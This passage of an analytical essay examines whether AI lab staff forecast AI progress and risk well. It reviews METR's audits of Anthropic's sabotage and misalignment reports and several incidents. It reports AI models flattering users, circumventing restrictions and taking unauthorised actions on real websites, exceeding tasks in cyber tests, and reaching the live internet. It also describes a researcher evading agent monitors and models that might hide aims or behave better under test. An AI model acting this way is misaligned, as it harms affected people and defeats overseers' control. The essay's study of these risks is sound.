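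Independent forecasters who expected slow progress have made the opposite mistake. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a researcher who had expected much slower progress than Kokotajlo admits having been too pessimistic in 2023 about mathematics and the labs' revenue. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) listed ten things that AI probably would not do in 2026. By August at least one of these predictions had proved wrong, because a model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, not much longer than a ten-year-old might need.

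The next table shows how some of these forecasts stood in December 2026. "Late" means the event came after the forecast date, and "early" means it came before.

| Forecast | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Amodei | Late |
| Unemployment could reach 10–20% by 2030 | Amodei | Open |
| Powerful AI by early 2027 | Anthropic | Open |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Altman | Late |
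| Automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI | Right, by its own account |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | Late |
| China starts nationalising AI research in mid-2026 | *AI 2027* | Wrong so far |
| AI surpasses humans at everything in 2027 | *AI 2027* | Open |
| Open models fade | Aschenbrenner | Wrong |
| No Olympiad gold before late 2025 | Superforecasters | Early |
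| AI can't match a child at Pokémon in 2026 | *Hurtling through 2026* | Wrong |

Lab leaders and former lab staff mostly expected AI developments too soon, while outsiders mostly expected them too late. Former staff no longer have a product to deliver, so their similar errors suggest that who joins a lab matters at least as much as the job. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is an especially clear case. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a slightly garbled but reasonable account of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article, also helped to write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. But Kokotajlo made the forecast a year before he joined OpenAI, so the job can't explain its accuracy or its expectation of rapid progress.

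Working at OpenAI also limited what Kokotajlo could say publicly about the future, and a promised sequel covering 2027 onwards did not appear until after he left. A comparison of published forecasts therefore leaves out whatever the labs' most accurate forecasters are not free to publish.

### The trouble with memorable predictions

The table lists famous forecasts, and forecasts become famous for reasons that have little to do with a person's usual accuracy. Journalists repeat a chief executive's bold claim, and critics repeat it again when it fails to come true on time, but people rarely quote dull predictions that came true. The opposite happens with people like Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay is well known largely because its predictions turned out well. Many other people wrote about the future of AI that year, and some were bound to do well by luck.

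A complete record avoids this problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them the next year. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partly right forecast counts as half. Someone could give a misleading impression of this record by picking only ten correct forecasts or only ten wrong ones.

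Comparison with the State of AI Report also suggests that the lab leaders' misses prove little. The AI Forecast Ledger had marked four of its first five settled predictions as misses, but a forecaster who is right 48% of the time has about a 22% chance of doing that badly on five independent questions. We also don't know whether the two sets of predictions were equally difficult, and the State of AI Report's graders were assessing their own predictions.

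The timing of the scoring also matters, because scores taken halfway through make optimists about AI progress look better than they will at the end. A prediction that AI will not do something by the end of the year can be proved wrong on any day but can be proved right only at the deadline. In August, therefore, some of the failures in *Hurtling through 2026* could already be visible, while none of its successes could be final. The reverse is true of a prediction that AI *will* do something, which can be confirmed early but cannot fail until the deadline.

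Some forecasts are so wide that almost no outcome could count against them. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that in January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. This is a reasonable way to express great uncertainty, but it means that the scenario in *AI 2027*, of which he is the lead author, could fail to occur in 2027 without showing that his probabilities were wrong.

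### Forecasts of harm

One of the few forecasts of harm that can already be checked concerns propaganda. According to Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* author has acknowledged that AI propaganda has not been as effective as feared. The same group had predicted AI's capabilities fairly well. This is only one example, but it suggests that forecasters who are good at predicting capabilities may still misjudge harms.

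Forecasting questions about how governments will respond to danger have been hard to settle, even after a relevant event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel when a government would restrict the release of an AI system. An export-control directive then suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

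Better forecasts of AI capability would settle only part of the disagreement about harm. When the tournament's organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that human-level or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. So if they have been too slow to expect powerful AI, their overall estimate was probably too low by their own reasoning. But the corrected estimate would still be only about a third of the AI experts' 3%.

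In a follow-up project, researchers looked for short-range questions that might settle the matter. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI, whose median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and 11 sceptics, whose median was 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant about 30. The participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and said how the answers to dozens of short-range questions would change their minds.

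Learning the answer to the best of those questions by 2030 would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The two sides largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also fairly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, of an outcome such as extinction or the loss of half the population. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

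One question that could have changed both groups' risk estimates was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Lab staff would probably see early signs of these abilities before anyone else, but they wouldn't learn from those signs how likely the abilities were to cause a disaster.

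### Forecasts over decades

Most of the AI forecasts that have resolved covered three years or less. For longer periods, the best evidence comes from politics. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a project that followed experts' predictions for almost 20 years. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert rated the chances of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They beat undergraduates but were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them.

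How they thought did make a difference. Tetlock called people who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and people who draw on many smaller ideas "foxes". Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. The idea that more computing power leads reliably to more capable AI could easily appeal to hedgehogs, inside the labs and outside. Forecasters who relied on it have also done well for several years, so it would be hard to tell a hedgehog from somebody with good judgement.

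Tetlock also found that simple statistical extrapolation beat the experts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives this as a reason to doubt AI experts' forecasts, but argues that long-term progress in many technologies is quite regular even when individual breakthroughs are not. Recent experience supports both points. Kokotajlo and colleagues relied heavily on straight lines through past data for their 2025 and 2026 forecasts, and in the 2022 tournament, simply extending the trend was at least as accurate as the participants' forecasts.

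Extrapolation is less useful for forecasting catastrophe, because there is no trend to extend. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their forecast became much less certain after 2026, when they expected AI to start speeding up its own development. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-range substitute questions are hard to find.

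Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored much longer-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons and that national borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders, even in the short range. Accuracy also declined faster with time for borders than for nuclear weapons.

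A possible reason is that only a few countries can build a bomb, and they need years of work that specialists can follow, whereas borders often change suddenly after a war or a collapse. AI capabilities look more like bomb programmes, since a few companies build the most capable models in huge data centres and publish many of their test results. Whether a capable model causes a disaster may depend more on accidents, politics and misuse, which seem closer to border changes. If the comparison is right, lab staff could have a lasting advantage in forecasting what AI will be able to do, but little or none in forecasting the harm.

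Two topics are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The specialists also studied nuclear programmes from the outside, so we can't infer from the results whether the people building a weapon would have forecast its spread as accurately.

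## What do independent reviewers find in labs' risk assessments?

Nobody can yet check most forecasts of AI catastrophe against events, but outsiders can check the arguments behind them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, often with access to confidential evidence. Anthropic's staff and the reviewers judge the same models, so differences in what people know matter less here than in surveys. Risk reports mostly concern existing models, so they are not long-range forecasts. But like long-range forecasters, their writers have to list ways AI could cause a catastrophe and judge how likely each one is.

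### How METR reviews a risk report

Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025, as practice for a future requirement of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted to describe the existing level of risk, not to argue that it met a preset standard. The report covers sabotage, meaning actions a model takes by itself, against its developers' intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

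The company's staff considered nine pathways to such a catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, corrupt the training data of later models or interfere with decisions in a major government. For each pathway, staff listed the factors that reduce the risk and estimated how strong they were. They also argued more generally that Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing, was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

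METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers checked this argument. Anthropic gave them both the full report and the version with its planned redactions, along with some test data and a draft review by an internal team whose job is to find faults. METR then asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody knew of any reason the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.

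METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR had interviewed one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check. If a tenth of the relevant staff knew of a problem, one randomly chosen employee would have only a 10% chance of knowing about it. METR held about 15 interviews for a later assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If those 15 employees were randomly chosen, there would be a 79% chance that at least one knew.

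METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise its report. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model under such pressure may learn to hide its real reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic staff investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

Something similar happened in August 2026, when staff assembling records for METR found some that their own search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these records revealed a fourth case of Claude gaining unauthorised access to an outside system. Both times, the company already had the information but had not noticed its significance. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's finding that people think more self-critically when they must answer to a well-informed audience.

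### Agreement about the risk, but less about the reasons

In October 2025 Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible, and METR agreed. METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it graded and mostly agreed with the other two. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the earlier problems.

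Anthropic and METR mainly disagreed about whether a model could hide bad intentions without planning to do so in its written reasoning. Anthropic thought this very unlikely in a model that made frequent mistakes on complex tasks. METR replied that keeping quiet about a goal may not be a complex task, because training could make it a habit. A model might also recognise that it was being tested without writing that down. METR still thought significant sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

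In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected they might have missed more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence that the model doesn't misbehave at every opportunity, but weak evidence that it isn't waiting for a better moment. NASA's managers drew too much comfort from 24 successful shuttle flights, and outside reviewers could make a similar mistake.

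In May METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. An AI that could do research by itself might speed up the development of weapons or of still more capable AI. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR agreed but thought the evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had to rely on the report alone.

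Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR criticised its small sample, its framing and its lack of detailed answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If, for example, all 16 people in a survey said the model couldn't replace a researcher, up to 17% of all staff might still think it could, at the usual 95% confidence level. With only 15 answers, the limit rises to 18%. The miscount therefore matters less than the small sample, unless the person who left the question blank would have said "yes".

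METR agreed with Anthropic anyway because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. The reviewers also pointed out that the argument had a gap, because AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's next risk report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. A company that only wanted reassuring results would have had little reason to raise the rating.

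In October, METR's reviewers assessed that section using only Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

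A lab and its reviewers can therefore agree about the risk today and still disagree about the risk from future models. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is badly misaligned and gets past the safeguards. The table gives invented probabilities for each condition.

| | Capable | Misaligned | Gets past safeguards | Risk today | Risk from a model that is certainly capable |
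|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Reviewer | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% | 10% |

The lab and the reviewer agree exactly about the danger of today's model, but the reviewer's estimate for a much more capable model is ten times the lab's. METR's agreement that the current risk is low is therefore little evidence that Anthropic's staff forecast long-range risk well.

### How much had AI sped up research?

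The clearest dispute over a number was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Staff were less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Their central estimate was just below two, and they thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but they said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

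For example, if an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3 and was equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. The chance would be lower if, as Anthropic believed, its estimate was probably too high, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

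If the threshold was a doubling of the pace, as the wording of the August report suggests, Anthropic's public statement resembles the euro countries' habit of forecasting deficits below the 3% limit. But the private report shows that staff had considered that the company might have crossed the threshold. The problem seems to have been the company's choice of what to publish, not its staff's inability to imagine that outcome.

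METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The reviewers would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Some of the difference between METR's estimate and the August report could also reflect a real change in pace, because METR was judging the pace in October and Anthropic was judging it in July.

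Outsiders had expected even less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. On this question, Anthropic's staff, who had a product to deliver, came closer to METR's eventual figure than critics who did not. Their access to internal data probably explains much of that advantage.

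### Judging one's own speed

Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff also gave much higher figures in informal polls in October, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier Redwood Research post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an outside researcher doubted that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast.

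AI can make individual researchers much faster while speeding up the company much less. Suppose that 55% of the time it takes to improve a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other 45% on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for training runs. Improving a model then takes 0.55/12 + 0.45, or about half as long as before. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that AI had at least doubled researchers' output, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

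People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. With AI, tasks actually took 19% longer than without it, and about 57% longer than the developers had predicted (1.19/0.76). Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts a 38% cut.

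Later data from METR (2026) suggested a speed-up. Developers returning from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both results could be due to chance. The true benefit may have been larger, because some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

None of these developers had to deliver an AI model, so the trial can't show how that responsibility affects judgement. But it is a good reason to distrust surveys in which lab staff estimate how much AI helps them, and METR made this argument from its earlier research when it criticised Anthropic's survey in May 2026. The direction of the error also matters, because the developers exaggerated what AI could do for them, whereas Anthropic's public statement in August understated it.

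### Do the faults show a lack of imagination?

If being responsible for delivery narrows the range of failures that staff imagine, reviewers should find that risk reports leave out some pathways to harm. Weak evidence in the reports has many other possible causes, such as haste or a lack of good tests. The table sorts METR's main criticisms of Anthropic's reports.

| Review | Criticism | Type of fault |
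|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A model might hide its aims without planning to in writing | Missing pathway |
| October 2025 | A model might steer safety research in the wrong direction | Missing pathway |
| October 2025 | Anthropic did not explain how difficult some kinds of sabotage would be | Weak evidence |
| March 2026 | Models might behave better when they recognise a test | Weak evidence |
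| May 2026 | The staff survey was small and included a miscounted answer | Weak evidence |
| May 2026 | AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it | Missing pathway |
| October 2026 | Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment | Weak evidence |
| November 2026 | Anthropic understated how much AI had sped up research | Wrong estimate |

METR never concluded that Anthropic had given the wrong overall level of catastrophic risk. It came closest in the dispute about acceleration, which concerns a speed rather than a probability.

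The first missing pathway is a borderline case because Anthropic had considered whether a model could hide its motives without written reasoning. METR thought Anthropic had dismissed the idea too quickly and underestimated how easy this might be. METR treated the second pathway, about steering research, as a minor issue. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could spoil particular experiments and given less attention to bad advice about which experiments to run.

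The gap that METR found in May 2026 turned out to matter most, because the February report had left out the way AI actually began to change research. By November, METR had concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, even though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Still, a lack of imagination probably doesn't explain this omission, because an earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Staff may have left this possibility out of the argument because they were trying to answer a narrower question about full automation, which would be an effect of process accountability rather than of pressure to deliver. Anthropic has since changed its threshold for automated research, according to the contents list of its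 *Risk Report* (2026).

METR's reviews are also a poor test of imagination because the reviewers start from Anthropic's list of pathways to sabotage. In 2025 METR accepted that if the risk from all nine pathways was low, the overall risk was low. Like the mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree, the reviewers may have overlooked causes missing from the list. The same problem would affect any review of the claim in Anthropic's August report that its "threat modeling is sufficient".

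Three missing pathways in a year could be a sign of bias, or could be normal for a new and difficult kind of document. To tell which, we would need to know how many gaps METR would find in a risk assessment written by people with no product to deliver.

The 2025 internal review allows a rough comparison within Anthropic. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote it for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, so they had the same employer as the main report's writers. Bowman and colleagues say that both the internal reviewers and METR endorsed the assessment of the risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. NASA's software testers also worked for the organisation whose product they criticised. Whether people's job is to find faults may therefore matter more than who employs them, although two reviews of one report can't establish that.

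### Four companies

Most of the published evidence concerns Anthropic, because it has released so much of its reasoning. The main exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try to do it and whether safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected that to change substantially within months.

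A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, playing the part of an AI model, evaded the monitoring with modest effort. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. An Anthropic employee proposed the exercise, which suggests that at least some staff were looking for failures.

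The report on the four companies can't show whether firms under more commercial pressure assess risk less well, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them. Each company could also have withdrawn at any time without METR announcing it. If companies with embarrassing results were more likely to withdraw, the published findings would make the industry look better than it is. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether others began and withdrew.

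### Whom do the reviewers answer to?

METR has no model to release, but its work depends on the companies' cooperation. It acknowledges that this dependence affected the pilot with the four companies. It gave them the option to leave silently, partly to maintain good relationships, and objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. The terms of its work at Anthropic have varied.

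| METR's work | Main evidence | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Full report, extra documents, written answers and one interview | Checked for confidential information and changed nothing |
| Pilot with four companies | Internal models and confidential information | Could leave silently or redact its own information, but not veto the final report |
| October 2026 review | Internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
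| November 2026 assessment | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redacted most of the key evidence |

In 2025 METR thought that Anthropic's redactions were fairly small and made for good reasons. A year later METR saw far more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement much more than before. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

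The reviewers also have personal ties to the companies. Bot Mutiny reports that a member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, after which a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but used free access to the company's models. Its position is a little like that of stock analysts whose banks hope to win business from the companies they cover.

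These ties could lead METR to understate risks, but like MIRI, it may attract people who are already worried about AI, which could lead it to overstate them. The available methods do little to limit either bias. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that companies rarely make claims about risk that outsiders can clearly verify or refute.

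In October 2026 Anthropic voluntarily began to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The arrangement could help separate the effects of knowledge and responsibility on risk estimates, because reviewers who aren't responsible for a launch will see much of what employees see. However, reviewers who work alongside a lab's staff for months may come to share their assumptions. If METR's estimates moved closer to Anthropic's, it would be hard to tell whether new evidence or daily contact had changed the reviewers' minds.

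## Did labs foresee the failures that later occurred?

Reviewers who start from a lab's list of dangers may overlook whatever the lab overlooked. Starting from real failures is a better test of the lab's imagination, because failures can happen whether or not anybody listed them. If the lab hadn't listed a failure, its staff had failed to imagine it. If they had listed it but thought it unlikely, they may have been overconfident. If they had listed it but never checked whether a particular model had the problem, their testing was at fault.

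| Failure | Kind |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users excessively (April 2025) | Listed but not measured |
| Claude took unintended actions on real websites (reported October 2026) | Listed, but judged rare in ordinary use and seldom measured in evaluations |
| An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access (September 2026) | Listed but judged unlikely |

None of the three cases was clearly a failure of imagination, though parts of the first two come close. None was a catastrophe, and staff may find it easier to foresee a flaw in their next model than a disaster ten years away.

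### A flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and soon published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and adjusting the models to produce more high-scoring answers. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

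For example, suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change of the same size raises their share to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested each change separately would have found no problem with either.

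Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, had experts try it, and offered it to a small number of users. It also ran safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user might cause. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. But none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signs from users.

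The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the model's flattery, because it partly measured how often people gave a thumbs-up, and the company had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. If flattery earns more approval, a flattering model will do well on that measure.

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Some of its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

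OpenAI's staff had imagined that ChatGPT might flatter users, but they seem to have been slower to see how much harm this could do, perhaps because they had not imagined enough of the situations in which it would be dangerous. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Flattery is more dangerous to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

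The case gives some support to the worry about accountability for delivery, because OpenAI put signs that the product would be popular ahead of its testers' doubts. But those testers were OpenAI's own people, and they noticed something wrong before the public did. If pressure to deliver played a part, it seems to have led the company to give their doubts less weight rather than kept staff from having them.

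### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken several kinds of action on real websites that it should not have. These included running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form, and getting around restrictions on data or on its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported that summer.

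Anthropic had been looking for this general kind of behaviour for more than a year. In May 2025, it published the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document describing its tests of the new models. The card included tests of how safely the models used computers, and it also covered reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. It was Anthropic's first system card to include a detailed assessment of misalignment.

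*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring later found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (individual responses). A rate of 0.01% would produce about 100 cases in every million completions, so a few incidents with little effect are not evidence that the estimate was wrong.

An average over ordinary use can also be a poor guide to unusual conditions. The same summary reports that when researchers wrote the beginning of Mythos Preview's response, the model acted destructively in 18–25% of coding tasks, much more often than the average. So Anthropic's staff knew that a model that almost always behaved well could still behave badly quite often under some conditions.

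Cybersecurity evaluations turned out to be one of those conditions. The tests require a model to be persistent and find ways around obstacles, and evaluators often turn off the safeguards that would stop it from hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one such test, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%) and affected real people and organisations. If the model had misbehaved in one completion in 10,000, each run would have needed about 2,300 completions to produce that many bad runs. The two figures come from different models, so this comparison is rough.

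Anthropic acknowledged that it had not paid enough attention to these tests. In its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed the summer's incidents on poor operational security and two faults in its models: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, which may have led them to explain away evidence that they were connected to the real internet. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. By then it monitored its staff's use of coding agents closely, but for most evaluations it only checked a sample of the records afterwards.

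One incident from January 2026 therefore went unnoticed until August. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious. Anthropic evidently could search on this scale, but it had not done so when the incident happened.

Staff who have a list of bad behaviours still need to work out where to look for them. If a lab lists four kinds of misbehaviour and uses its models in five settings, such as training, outside evaluations and everyday work, it has 20 combinations to check. Anthropic had listed the behaviour and was watching for it in several settings, but it seems to have underestimated the risk that a test for dangerous abilities could itself do harm. In its August post, Anthropic mentions no earlier warning about that risk, so this part of the failure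 may have happened because the lab did not imagine it.

But accountability for delivery is an unlikely explanation, because the UK institute, which had no product to release, made a similar mistake. It had deliberately given the model internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and had not told it to stay off the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says the abilities of the newest models were catching top researchers off guard. Outside testers whose whole job was to look for danger were apparently no better prepared than the lab.

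### The model that reached the internet

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

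OpenAI had thought of this failure, because its safety case depended on the failure not happening. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The argument also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. If the two assumptions were independent and each had a 95% chance of holding, there was still about a 10% chance that at least one was false.

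By September, OpenAI also had good reasons to doubt the first assumption. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent gain internet access it was not supposed to have, and in July the company disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Presumably staff believed they had since fixed the weaknesses. This looks like overconfidence about a known danger, and it resembles the planning fallacy more than the fault-tree experiment, in which people overlooked causes missing from a diagram.

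We can't tell whether delivery pressure contributed to that overconfidence. OpenAI stopped work on its best models for 11 days, which must have been expensive, so it was evidently willing to put safety ahead of speed once it knew about the problem. That is weak evidence of how staff had judged the risk beforehand, when caution would have meant delaying work over a problem that might never occur.

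### Who had thought of these failures first?

One of the best-known early lists of failures like these, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came mostly from lab researchers. Three of its six authors worked at Google, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. One worked at OpenAI, and the other two were at Stanford and Berkeley. If working at a lab narrows people's imagination, outsiders should have been the first to describe such failures.

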